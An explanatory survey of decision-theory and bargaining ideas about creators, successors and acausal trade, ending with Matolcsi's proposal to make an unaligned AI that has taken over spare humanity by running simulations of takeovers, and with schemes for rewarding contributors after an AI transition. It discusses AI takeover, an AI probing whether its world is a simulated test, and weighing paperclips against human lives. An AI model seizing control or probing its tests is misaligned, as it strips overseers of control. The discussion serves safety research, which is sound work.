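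The agent does not necessarily owe her anything. In Procreation, you have children because of what the decision implies about your own existence, and your father gets nothing out of it. The moral principle about sacrifices adds little support for an obligation, because nobody seeks existence beforehand or can return it. Pettigrew thinks obligations are weakest when the recipient neither sought the benefit nor could have given it up.

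Nor is it clear that the agent has gained anything. Someone who never exists isn't badly off, so there may be no lower level of welfare from which making the agent raised it. Schwarz avoids the question by stipulating that you value existing. An agent can prefer a world that contains it to one that does not, even if it would not have been worse off in the second, and functional decision theory needs only the preference. But a builder may be deciding whether her agent will have that preference. (An agent with a fierce love of existence would also be in a weaker position in any bargain over how to split the gains.)

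An agent that doesn't value its own existence for its own sake has to compare policies by how they affect the things it does value. Suppose it wants forests protected, and its work will protect forests worth 100 to it, or 80 if it repays its maker. If its maker would otherwise have built nothing and the forests would have disappeared, a policy of repaying, and so getting built, is worth 80 to the agent, and a policy that leaves it unbuilt is worth 0. But if she would otherwise have built another agent with similar aims, whose work the first agent would value at 90, the first agent does better with a policy that leaves it unbuilt.

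### Making one's own later self

People also shape their own later selves. Someone who joins the police may come to value conformity more than she does now, and someone who has a child may come to care less about evenings with friends. Pettigrew asks which self's values should guide such a choice.

He proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group, and decide on behalf of the group. She uses her present probabilities, which should already take account of what her earlier selves knew. For values, she takes a weighted average:

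value of an act = the sum, over every outcome s, of P(s) × (w1 × u1(s) + w2 × u2(s) + …)

Here P(s) is the probability of outcome s if she chooses the act, u1 is how much her first self values that outcome, w1 is the weight she gives that self, and so on. The weights add up to one, and they can differ between outcomes because the selves do too. For example, a self who values conformity may exist only in the futures where she joins the police.

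Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between police work and a job as a conservation officer. He treats her as three selves: past, present and future. All three would value the conservation job at 6. Her past and present selves value police work at 2, but if she joins the police, her future self will value it at 18. With equal weights, police work scores higher, at about 7.3. Conservation scores higher if her future police self has a weight below one quarter.

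Under equal weights, a person could often score highest by learning to love whatever surrounds her, even an oppressive society that she could have helped to change. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to her present ones, at least on the matters the decision affects. He does not think rationality requires any particular set of weights.

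An agent's past values can also count in its decisions. Suppose Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and took up physics. She now has offers from a band and a university, and she owes the university offer to her earlier work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her old wish to be a musician, though many philosophers would tell her to ignore it. If she joins the band for that reason, she acts for an earlier self who can no longer benefit in any ordinary sense. Her choice resembles repayment by a later party that has no wish to repay.

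Fernando, by contrast, does not trust his later self to share his aims. He can sign up now for a pension that will give a tenth of his payments to charity, and he can't reverse the decision later. He knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign. He also argues that Fernando would not have to give in merely because his retired self felt more strongly about the money. Stronger opposing feelings would put that self further from Fernando's present values, so Fernando should give it less weight.

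This works only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose the retired self cares 10 about keeping the money and has a weight of 0.3, so its influence is 3. If it cared 40 and its weight fell to 0.1, its influence would rise to 4. The weight would have to fall below 0.075 to bring the influence below 3, and the general proposal doesn't guarantee that it will.

Another problem, which Pettigrew takes from work on group decisions, is that the proposal's answer can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, and staying at home is worth 0 to each of them. Maura would enjoy a biography of the president (worth 3) and hate a political drama (−5), while Noni has the opposite tastes. Each is 75 percent sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each values going at 1. If they average those values, they go. But if they first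 average their tastes for each kind of film, both kinds score −1, and they stay at home. Pettigrew accepts that the same reversal can occur when a person's selves at different times hold different beliefs, though he argues that he can deal with it.

A builder could apply the proposal to an agent she is about to make by giving some weight to its values as well as her own. If she weighted them equally, she would have a reason to make an agent that is delighted by whatever it will get, including a life of repaying her. Weighting by closeness would prevent some of this, but it is harder to defend here than in Fernando's case, because she would be discounting somebody else for disagreeing with her, while he discounts his own future self.

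She also can't justify her choice by saying that the agent will be glad she made it that way. Pettigrew discusses a woman, Deborah, who has a virus and can either conceive now or wait three months. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Deborah would love that child and be glad she had it, but she would be just as glad of a healthy child conceived later. Her later gladness therefore favours neither choice, and her present preference for the healthy child decides between them. Similarly, if an agent will be glad of its wishes whatever they are, its gladness can't help its builder choose which wishes to give it.

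### When trust changes the agent

A builder's attitude can also affect whether her agent repays. Suppose agents follow the policy that works best with the kind of builder they had. A trusting builder helps her agent without examining it. A distrustful builder first spends 3 studying how her agent would reason, and helps only if she predicts that it will repay. Her predictions are right nine times in ten.

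An agent with a distrustful builder would have had little chance of help unless its policy was to repay, so it repays. An agent with a trusting builder has no such reason to repay, because it would have received help whatever its policy was. Since some agents may have other motives, 90 percent of agents with distrustful builders might repay, for example, and 10 percent of those with trusting builders.

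Suppose a forecaster expects 95 percent of builders to be distrustful, and announces that a typical agent is 86 percent likely to be a repayer. A builder reads this and decides not to spend 3 on a study, because she expects to get back 17.2 on average for her 10. But skipping the study makes her a trusting builder, so her average return is 2.

| What the builder does | Chance that her agent is a repayer | Her average result |
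|---|---|---|
| Helps without a study | 10% | −8 |
| Studies the agent, then helps if it passes | 90% | +5 |

The forecast was accurate for the population as a whole, but it mostly described what happens after distrust. She needed the chance of repayment if she trusted the agent and the chance if she did not. This part of her decision is not acausal. Her choice comes first and affects what the agent does, so she would already use the two separate chances under causal decision theory.

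### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecaster could try to allow for the builders' reactions. Economists faced the same problem with public price forecasts, which can change what people produce and therefore the prices themselves. In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can sometimes find a forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

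Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result once people have responded to it. The forecast is consistent if R(P) = P. At least one consistent forecast exists if the result stays within fixed limits and changes continuously as the forecast changes. For example, suppose the forecast is a single probability. At 0 percent, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100 percent it cannot be higher. Because the result changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the two must be equal somewhere.

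The builders' behavior may change abruptly at some forecast level. Suppose they all skip the study if the forecast is above 50 percent and all carry it out otherwise. Any forecast above 50 percent makes the true figure 10 percent, and any other forecast makes it 90 percent, so no forecast is consistent. If builders instead vary in how cautious they are, and the share who skip the study equals the forecast, then the true figure is 90 percent minus 0.8 times the forecast, and a forecast of 50 percent is consistent.

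The forecast that 50 percent of agents will be repayers is correct overall, but it is still a poor guide for any one builder. Half of the builders carry out the study, and nine-tenths of their agents are repayers, compared with one-tenth for the builders who skip it.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that are correct on average, even if people's reactions are not smooth, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. She can learn to do so efficiently by watching how people respond. When all builders switch at 50 percent, she could announce 49 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half. The first announcement leads to 90 percent repayers and the second to 10 percent, so both the forecasts and the results average 50 percent. Perdomo points out that forecasts can pass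 demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

A consistent forecast can be hard to find even where one exists. As Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe her. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

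A forecaster can also have an incentive to publish an inconsistent forecast. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* concerns forecasters who are scored for accuracy and whose forecasts affect the outcome. Such a forecaster can gain by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose agents respond well to confidence, so that the chance of repayment is 30 percent plus half the published forecast. The consistent forecast is then 60 percent. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, announcing 60 percent gives her an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100 percent raises the true chance to 80 percent and lowers her average penalty to 0.20.

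The builder can avoid most of these problems by asking for two forecasts, one for each choice she could make. In the example, these are 10 percent if she skips the study and 90 percent if she carries it out. Both remain correct however she responds, provided the forecasts affect the agent only through her choice. They are hard to check, though, because each builder sees the result of only one choice. If few builders trust their agents, there will be little evidence about how agents behave when trusted.

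Forecasts of this kind could also give agents a reason to repay trusting builders. Suppose a forecaster examines each design and predicts whether it would repay a builder who did not study it, and builders help only the designs predicted to repay. If the forecaster is right nine times in ten, repaying such builders is again the better policy for the agent. But these builders are no longer trusting in the original sense, because they rely on someone else's study of the design.

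## How a bargain with possible successors would be divided

In the running example the later party repays 20, but any repayment between 10 and 100 would leave both parties better off than no help. The two cannot negotiate the figure, so each has to work out alone what the other will settle on, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main railway station. Economists call such an obvious answer a *Schelling point*. Treutlein suggests that agents who never meet could use a standard rule from bargaining theory as their Schelling point.

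### Two formulas

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises

(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

Here u1 and u2 are what the two parties get from the bargain, and d1 and d2 are their *disagreement points*, or what each gets without a bargain. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no joint gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions alike, its result does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and its result does not change if unchosen options are removed.

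In the running example, a repayment of r leaves the earlier party with r − 10 and the later party with 100 − r. The product of these two amounts is largest at a repayment of 55, which gives each party 45. By this rule, a repayment of 20 is a very good deal for the later party.

Suppose the earlier party is deciding which successor to create, and she and the successor will have 100 to divide. If both would get 0 without a bargain, the rule gives each of them 50. If she could get 40 by creating someone else, the rule maximises (x − 40) × (100 − x), where x is her share, and she gets 70. In effect, she takes her 40 first and they split the other 60 equally.

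The other formula comes from John Harsanyi. He showed in 1955 that if a group chooses rationally under risk, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities (numbers for how much each of them values an outcome):

w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + …

The theorem does not determine the weights. With two parties, only the ratio of the weights matters, so the bargain depends only on the exchange rate between what one party wants and what the other does.

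Treutlein shows that parties who act separately must use the same weights to capture all the available gains. Suppose each of two parties counts the other's gains at half the value of its own. Each can give the other 1.5 by giving up 1, but declines because half of 1.5 is less than 1. If both had used equal weights, both would have given, and each would have gained 0.5.

Maximising a weighted sum is a poor way to divide money that both parties value at face value, because the party with the larger weight gets everything, and with equal weights every division scores the same. It works better if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose each party values resources at their square root, so that 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth about 7.1. Equal weights then give an equal split, and if one party's weight is about one and a half times the other's, the split is 70 to 30. The Nash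 solution also maximises some weighted sum, so one can think of Nash's rule as a way to choose the weights.

Treutlein argues against dividing a bargain by rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range and adding them up, because this can leave a party worse off than it would be without a bargain, and such a party has no reason to take part.

### What each side gets without a bargain

When the two parties divide 100 in money, the Nash rule gives the earlier party half of (100 + her disagreement point − the successor's). The split therefore depends heavily on the disagreement points, which are hard to determine here. A party to a wage negotiation can walk out, but agents who never communicate have no talks to leave, as Treutlein points out, so it is unclear what would count as failing to agree.

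For a successor that she might never create, one could set the no-deal payoff at the value the successor would place on the world without it. Suppose it wants forests protected, and the agent she would create instead would protect forests that the successor values at 20. Her share is then 60 instead of 70, and the successor gets 40.

Treutlein considers two ways to set the disagreement point. One assumes that without a bargain everyone would pursue their own aims. The other is the *threat point*, where each party chooses what it would do without a bargain so as to strengthen its position. Suppose the earlier party says that without a deal she will create an agent that still gives her 40 but burns forests, which gives the successor −60. The formula then gives her all 100 and the successor nothing. The successor would have received 20 if her plan without a deal had been to build the alternative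 she preferred. Treutlein proves that bargains based on threat points can be worse for a party than no cooperation at all. He thinks coercion should not matter between agents who make no explicit threats, but he leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

### How to get a larger share

An earlier party who knows that her successor will apply one of these formulas can change what goes into it.

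She can increase her share by creating rivals to the successor. Suppose she starts with no alternative, so that she would get 50, and then spends 10 on preparing a second design that would give her 40. Her share rises to 70, which leaves her 10 better off after subtracting what she spent. The successor is 20 worse off, and their combined total falls from 100 to 90. She gains even more from two equally good designs. If the first would give her 50, she can use that as her disagreement point with the second and get 75, then return to the first with 75 as her disagreement point and get 87.5, and so on towards 100.

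She can also increase her share by adding agents who share her values. Suppose she wants the 100 spent on forests and the successor wants it spent on cities. If she adds two more agents who want forests, and each counts as a full party with a disagreement point of 0, the rule maximises x × x × x × (100 − x), where x is the amount spent on forests, and forests get 75. With nine agents who want forests, including her, forests get 90.

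Under the weighted sum, a party can get a larger share by exaggerating how strongly it cares. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that benefits so much more from everything than anyone else does that maximising total utility would mean giving it everything. People who discuss how distant civilisations might merge their values worry that an agent could turn itself into something like a utility monster before the merger. With square-root values and equal weights, a successor that comes to care three times as strongly as the other gets 90 of the 100.

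Nash's rule is immune to that trick because it ignores the scale on which each party's utility is measured. But the division still depends on how quickly additional units lose value to each party. If the earlier party's utility is the square root of its share and the successor values every unit equally, the successor gets two-thirds. A designer who wanted her agent to bargain well with others could therefore make it value each additional unit as much as the last.

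Some writers conclude that we should decide who counts as a party, and whose preferences count as genuine, before applying any formula for adding up utilities. The combined set of values also has to hold up if some of the parties unite against it.

Treutlein studies that last problem under the name *coalitional stability*. Suppose two possible successors are each 49 percent likely to come to power, a third is 2 percent likely, and whichever one wins will have 100 to spend. If the bargain gives all three equal weight and each values resources at their square root, each can count on resources of 33, which are worth about 5.8 to it. If the two likely ones make a private deal to split everything equally, each gets a value of about 6.9 on average, so they leave the third one out. Treutlein shows that even the Nash solution is sometimes unstable, because it takes account of what each party could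 get alone but not what subgroups could get together. He also shows that if those left out of a deal would go back to pursuing their own aims, there may be no stable bargain.

### Shares that follow power

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik ties each side's share to its chance of winning a fight. Under his rule, extra copies of an agent don't increase its share unless they give it more power.

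In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. The two movements are racing to build the first AI with general human-level abilities, and the winner will control the future. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so each has an expected value of 50. But the welfarists could agree to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. He supposes that each side would value this compromise at 60.

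If the sides are unequal, Tomasik thinks the stronger one will get more, however unfair that seems. He calls this principle "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it. He also thinks a small movement that may grow should avoid settling early for too little. But he admits that holding out is risky, citing Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

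Some agents would rather fight than compromise. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. With 100 units of matter at stake, this agent values an even chance of getting everything at 5,000 and a guaranteed half at 2,500. Tomasik expects such agents to be rare.

A rule based on power rewards people for seeking power. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that Treutlein models) gives a reason to hold back from seeking it. Suppose a supporter of faction A can spend her money on defeating faction B or on something both factions want. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the reverse choice and thinks about it in much the same way. If A's supporter chooses what both factions want, that is evidence that B's supporter does too. Faction A then loses a little influence here but gains a little on the other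 planet, and both factions get more of what they both want. Finnveden doesn't consider this very important in practice, because he doesn't see the rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, mainly as a contest between values of this kind.

### Before and after the winner is known

Suppose exactly one of two equally likely successors will come to power, and the winner will have 100 units to spend. Each successor values spending on its own goals at the square root of the amount spent. If the winner keeps everything, each successor's expected value is 5. If the winner always spends half on what the loser would have wanted, each successor's expected value is about 7.1, which is 41 percent more. Before the outcome is known, both would agree to share. Afterwards, the loser does not exist, and sharing would reduce the winner's value from 10 to about 7.1.

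Weights fixed beforehand would be one to one. Weights fixed afterwards would be one to nothing.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld asks how agents who reason alike but live in distant parts of a large universe should take each other's values into account. He argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of those values, with weights chosen so that everyone gains equally if everyone adopts it. The weights do not depend on which agent one is.

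The same idea applies to successors of unequal power. Suppose one is 80 percent likely to win and the other 20 percent. If the winner keeps everything, their expected utilities are 8 and 2. Weights of about 2.8 to 1 divide the 100 into 88 and 12 whoever wins, which raises those utilities to 9.4 and 3.4, a gain of 1.4 each. The Nash solution gives the weaker one slightly more, 18. Under the 88 to 12 split, the stronger successor gives up 12 if it wins and gets 88 from its rival if it loses.

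Dividing gains equally requires a way to compare one agent's gains with another's, and Oesterheld assumes for most of his argument that there is one. He also argues that an agent should help others who reason as it does even if they can do nothing in return, because its choice is evidence about whether other agents will help it when it can do nothing for them. A successor that has won would be in this position towards a rival that never came to power, since the rival could not return its help.

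In Treutlein's model, each agent knows its own *type*, meaning its values and circumstances, and forms beliefs about how common other types are in light of its own. Treutlein finds that the gains from trade depend on these beliefs, because each agent weights what it gives up by the frequency of its own type and what it receives by the frequency of the others.

Here is how the gains shrink when two types have equal resources and square-root values, and each holds the same belief about how common the other is:

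| Belief that another agent is of the other type | Share of resources given to the other type's aims | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this pattern "double decrease". Each type gives less to a partner it thinks is rare, and also puts less weight on what it gets back. The decrease is slower if extra resources lose value faster, as they do with logarithmic values.

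If there is only one world, a successor that has taken power is in the bottom row, because it knows that its rival lost. If the universe is large enough for the rival to have won elsewhere, the successor may be in a higher row. Finnveden notes that followers of evidential decision theory can lose influence this way by learning more. A successor that has won has to choose as though it did not know this in order to stay in the 50 percent row.

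### Paying for mercy in other futures

The simulated tests in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* are a bargain of this kind between two possible successors of today's world. One is a civilisation that has kept control of advanced AI. The other is an unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those of its makers, that has taken control. He proposes that people who keep control should pay, in their own future, for mercy that AIs show in futures where people lost it. The plan has four steps:

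1. A civilisation that has kept control spreads through space. It uses a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI.
2. In some of the simulations, an unaligned AI takes over. It can't tell whether its world is real.
3. The AI prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leaves people unharmed. It then rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
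4. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it and give it no planets.

An AI that has really taken over, and has read about the plan, has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. Sparing people means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining 10 if its world is simulated. It should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

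Matolcsi would reduce the 10 planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would give it 2 planets if it left only a remnant of humanity alive, or killed everyone but kept their minds running on computers. The AI would accept 2 planets only if it thought the chance that it was in a simulation was more than one-third. Matolcsi would add 10 planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not mind and that he later approved of.

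The terms depend on how often civilisations keep control. If half of them do, each civilisation that keeps control has to give slightly more than one planet for every planet that an AI spares elsewhere. If one in ten does, it has to give more than 9, and if one in a hundred does, more than 99. It can give 10 planets in each of 10 simulations or 100 planets in a single one. For an AI that maximises its expected number of paperclips, only the total matters, which is why Soares says that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi accepts this for such AIs but would still run many simulations, in case the AI takes the possibility that it is simulated more seriously than an abstract argument about trade.

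In his view, this is basically acausal trade. It works because the two sides value planets differently. The paperclip-maker values its billionth planet as much as its first, whereas many people care far more about saving Earth than about a few extra planets in a universe full of them. The bargain is bad for someone who only wants to maximise total happiness, because people give up more planets than they save. Matolcsi wants it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Finnveden likewise notes that this kind of cooperation gives an AI a reason for mercy only if some distant agents particularly want civilisations like ours to survive.

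An AI that spares humanity may lose more than the use of Earth. If the fastest way to build spacecraft would make the planet uninhabitable, sparing people would also delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year, after allowing for aliens who may also be expanding. If the roughly 8 billion people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, 80 people's shares would equal one year's maximum loss.

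An AI that cares only about its own survival might accept a harsher bargain. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human values and would protect it. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50 percent chance of survival, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25 percent. A commenter objected that other civilisations would also make offers to such an AI, so it could demand more for whatever it has to give. Matolcsi agreed that this made the harsher bargain less likely to work.

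The lucky civilisation also doesn't know which AI to reward. One critic in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* supposed that there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible kinds, far too many for anyone to reward them all. Matolcsi replied that each lucky civilisation can pick one at random. If there are a hundred equally common kinds of AI and a hundred lucky civilisations, each kind gets one reward on average. No single civilisation has to reward them all, as long as civilisations pick each kind in proportion to how often it actually takes over.

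Lucius Bushnaq argued that an AI that had won could also run simulations. It could run enough in which young AIs do well by ignoring people that its younger self would have little reason to think people were watching. He expects ordinary bargaining to decide the outcome. If Alice and Bob would fight over a pie, and Bob has only a tiny chance of winning, Bob can expect a share about equal to that chance. Humanity's share might be enough to keep it alive for a year but not for a billion years. Matolcsi answered that the AI would have to offer more than people would, and some people would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to get one.

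### How rare the lucky are

Soares generally thinks that people cannot expect generosity from an AI whose mind they can't read. He accepts that survivors could in principle trade for mercy in other worlds, but doubts that there are enough survivors. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of keeping control may be unsure whether the problem is easy or hard for a civilisation like ours. If it is hard, nearly all worlds that begin like ours fail, and the share that keep control is well below 20 percent.

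He puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every chance event splits the world into branches. Suppose a doomed world could have been saved only if 75 events, each with even odds, had all gone the right way. Only about one branch in 4 × 10²² survives, and even if the people in it gave away everything they had, they could barely buy a single star for those in the other branches.

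Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic for the odds to be that bad. Another commenter noted that Soares's own birth, like anyone's, depended on tiny chance events. If Soares believes his work has reduced the danger by even one part in 10 billion, the commenter argued, such events must save far more branches than one in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that 75 lucky events could make a great difference if they began 50 years ago, but his best guess was that a doomed world would need more than 75 if they began today.

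Survivors whose history separated from ours earlier would be more common, but they would have more lost worlds to care about and less reason to choose ours. Soares compares the arrangement to an insurance pool whose members tend to fail together, so premiums are high.

Soares and Matolcsi then tried to arrange a bet, and while working out the terms, Soares conceded part of the argument. He had thought simulators would spread their payments over so many imaginary AIs that a real one would hardly ever benefit. He now accepted that they could wait until some real species in their own region was about to launch a dangerous AI, and make their offer to that AI. As long as the simulations were convincing, the AI should be willing to accept. He still thought the result was more like aliens buying us than like surviving humans rescuing their cousins.

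### Whether the lucky would still pay

Before people know whether they will keep control, giving up a few planets looks like a small sacrifice to insure against losing it. Once they have kept control, they know they are safe, so giving those planets to AIs that would make paperclips looks like a waste.

Defenders of the plan compare it to insurance that people buy before they know their own risk. If many civilisations each think their chance of losing control is 50 percent, they would all gain by agreeing to rescue one another before thinking further. With a little more thought, any of them could learn that its chance is really 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. Critics reply that nobody sells cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The defenders answer that he could have bought it at the age of ten. But an offer that lapses once a civilisation learns more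 about its own risk is suspicious, and a competent civilisation may prefer to keep thinking and look for a better deal.

Matolcsi wanted to commit now because he expected his feelings to change. A million years after the danger had passed, he might decide that 10 planets were too much to give for one. A commenter, Buck, advised him to promise only that he would think about it carefully later, since acausal trade could be very dangerous. Dai, who had proposed updateless choice, said that no commitment was possible, because nothing people do today would bind them in the far future. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the child grows up to ignore.

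Matolcsi thought that a rich adult would usually honour such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai doubted it. A small fraction means little to a rich person today because he soon runs out of useful things to buy. But people who want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible will never run out of uses for their wealth, so even a hundred-millionth will matter to them.

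Dai added that he no longer fully endorsed updateless choice, though he knew of no specific theory he preferred. If his future self followed it, he would do so because he thought it right at the time, not because he had once promised to. Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, cares only about what happens in the real world, so he sees no reason to act for the sake of outcomes that did not occur. In his view, the lucky are like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, who would be better off keeping his money.

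The bargain can survive some doubt about whether the lucky will pay. One reader pointed out that a young AI won't know this either, and suggested that it would put the chance at 50 percent. It should then spare people if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it is in a simulation of this kind, paid or unpaid. If it puts the chance of payment at 1 percent, the chance that it is in a simulation has to be about 91 percent. The lucky can make up for some of this doubt if they actually run more simulations.

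The AI also has to decide early, because sparing people requires the greatest sacrifice during the takeover and just afterwards. At that point it may not yet be able to predict whether a distant civilisation would reward it for doing so. A commenter who otherwise supported the plan thought this might make a binding promise from humanity necessary, along with similar promises from others.

Matolcsi eventually agreed with Buck that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to deal with blackmail between distant agents. He instead made the weaker promise that, if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightened he was.

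## Proposals to reward past contributors after an AI transition

Some people who work on AI safety say the possibility of future rewards already influences what they do. They expect AI systems to outperform people at most kinds of work, perhaps within decades. If humanity comes through that transition safely, whoever is in charge afterwards may control far more resources than anyone does now, and could give some to the people who helped. One safety researcher says he sometimes thinks about such rewards and suspects that many others do too, at least implicitly, when they accumulate wealth, try to gain control of AI systems or wonder what their impact certificates will be worth.

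In these proposals, the safety worker is the earlier party and the civilisation after the transition is the later one. Her work makes it more likely that the later party will exist and be able to repay her, but by then it will have no further use for her help.

### Four rules for dividing the future

The researcher thinks that after a good transition, people should ask a superintelligent AI that shares their values how to divide everything. He still wants to discuss the question now, because a later decision can influence people today only if they can predict it. He compares four rules. Their differences show in the case of an engineer who can spend a spare year either building up a stake in an AI company or checking the company's models for hidden aims.

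If people will receive resources in proportion to what they control at the time of the transition, a self-interested person does best by building up their stake. One researcher thinks this rule would be a moral catastrophe if the owners used their wealth badly. The rule also rewards people today for putting control of AI ahead of making it safe.

If everyone alive at the transition gets an equal share, hers will be the same size whichever way she uses her year. But the rule gives her a reason to spread her ideals, and even to bring into the world more people who hold them, since each will have a share to spend. The researcher mainly worries that people alive at the transition would rule over everyone born later.

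A third possibility is to use resources wherever they do the most good, without favoring people who already exist. The researcher regards this as close to ideal, though it gives the engineer no selfish reason to do the safety work, and people alive now may not agree to it. One critic thought they would have a reason to prevent it, because the rule might not protect them if an AI could do more good by using their atoms for something else.

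The remaining rule divides resources by how much good each person did before the transition. It gives the engineer the strongest reason to check the models, but the people it rewards most may do little good with what they receive.

The researcher thinks the best of these options is some combination of doing the most good and rewarding past contributions. Another reader explained that rewarding past helpers is a means to doing the most good, because the prospect of a reward makes a good future more likely. Someone who cares only about the greatest good would therefore still set aside some resources for past helpers.

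One person also defended equal shares. He argued that people who want the greatest good for everyone should use their own shares for it, and that taking his for that purpose would invite people like him to retaliate. Another person replied that if he did not know whether he would be born before or after the transition, he would not want the early people to take everything. The defender answered that he saw no reason to ignore what he knew, and that people born later may be so different that he could not have been one of them. He also saw no need to promise anything now, because a superintelligent AI acting for him would find any sound argument for sharing with them. But a promise that nobody makes or predicts today cannot influence what people do before the transition.

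### Shares that might buy galaxies

The researcher thinks people are fairly unlikely to be rewarded for the control they have now, because that would require AI that is safe enough to obey its owners but not good enough to do better. People who expect this outcome already have a reason to buy shares. *On Owning Galaxies* says that serious people believe OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and attributes this belief to a lack of imagination about the future.

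A reply to *On Owning Galaxies* defends it as one scenario among many. If AI is not aligned with what people want, nobody gets anything. An AI could care about humanity enough to redistribute all wealth, but the reply points out that current research does not aim for such an AI and that companies have no reason to change course. AI might instead keep following its maker's written specification in the spirit the company intended, which could leave existing property in place.

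*Dos Capital* quotes several people who doubt that property would survive. Yudkowsky compares a legal claim against a superintelligence to writing "I own you" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, says that property has not been robust to changes of this size in the past. Others worry that property will survive. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which wealth held before the transition turns into permanent rights over cosmic resources, even though the poorest people in that scenario would be rich by the standards of 2026.

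*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that only the very richest will live well after the transition. It describes futures ruled by an oligarchy as a very narrow range of outcomes between total annihilation and plenty for all. It suggests that even in those futures, the worst case is owning a moon in a charitable billionaire's galaxy.

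Anyone who buys AI shares for this reason is making an ordinary trade on an expected future, because she expects courts, or machines that obey them, to respect her claim. Rewards for past contributions are different because the contributor has no claim that anyone would have to respect.

### Gambling with everyone's life

Rewarding people for what they achieved can encourage dangerous gambles. A critic of the four rules asked readers to imagine choosing between two plans:

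- **Plan A:** a 90 percent chance that everyone dies and a 10 percent chance that I save the world.
- **Plan B:** an 85 percent chance that everyone dies and a 15 percent chance that someone else saves it.

Plan B is better for everyone else. But suppose the person choosing values living through a good transition at 100, and she gets an extra reward if she is the one who saves the world. Plan B is worth 15 to her. Plan A is worth a tenth of the sum of 100 and the reward, so she prefers it if she values the reward at more than 50. She can't be penalized for failure, because nobody survives it.

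The critic thought this would attract selfish, reckless and power-hungry people, especially those who want a future that most others do not. He saw no way to get the incentives exactly right without also punishing, perhaps terribly, reckless people who happen to succeed. He disliked that idea and suggested a cap on rewards instead, so that someone among the most helpful 1 percent might receive about as much as someone who saved the world. In the example, a cap below 50 removes the temptation to choose plan A, but it also gives people less reason to make a very large sacrifice.

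Another reader rejected any scheme that sets out to make someone's life as bad as possible. He suggested that everyone start with one full share of the future and lose part of it for endangering the world, with no share falling below zero. For example, someone whose actions destroy two-thirds of the branches into which history splits would keep a third of a share in the branches that survive.

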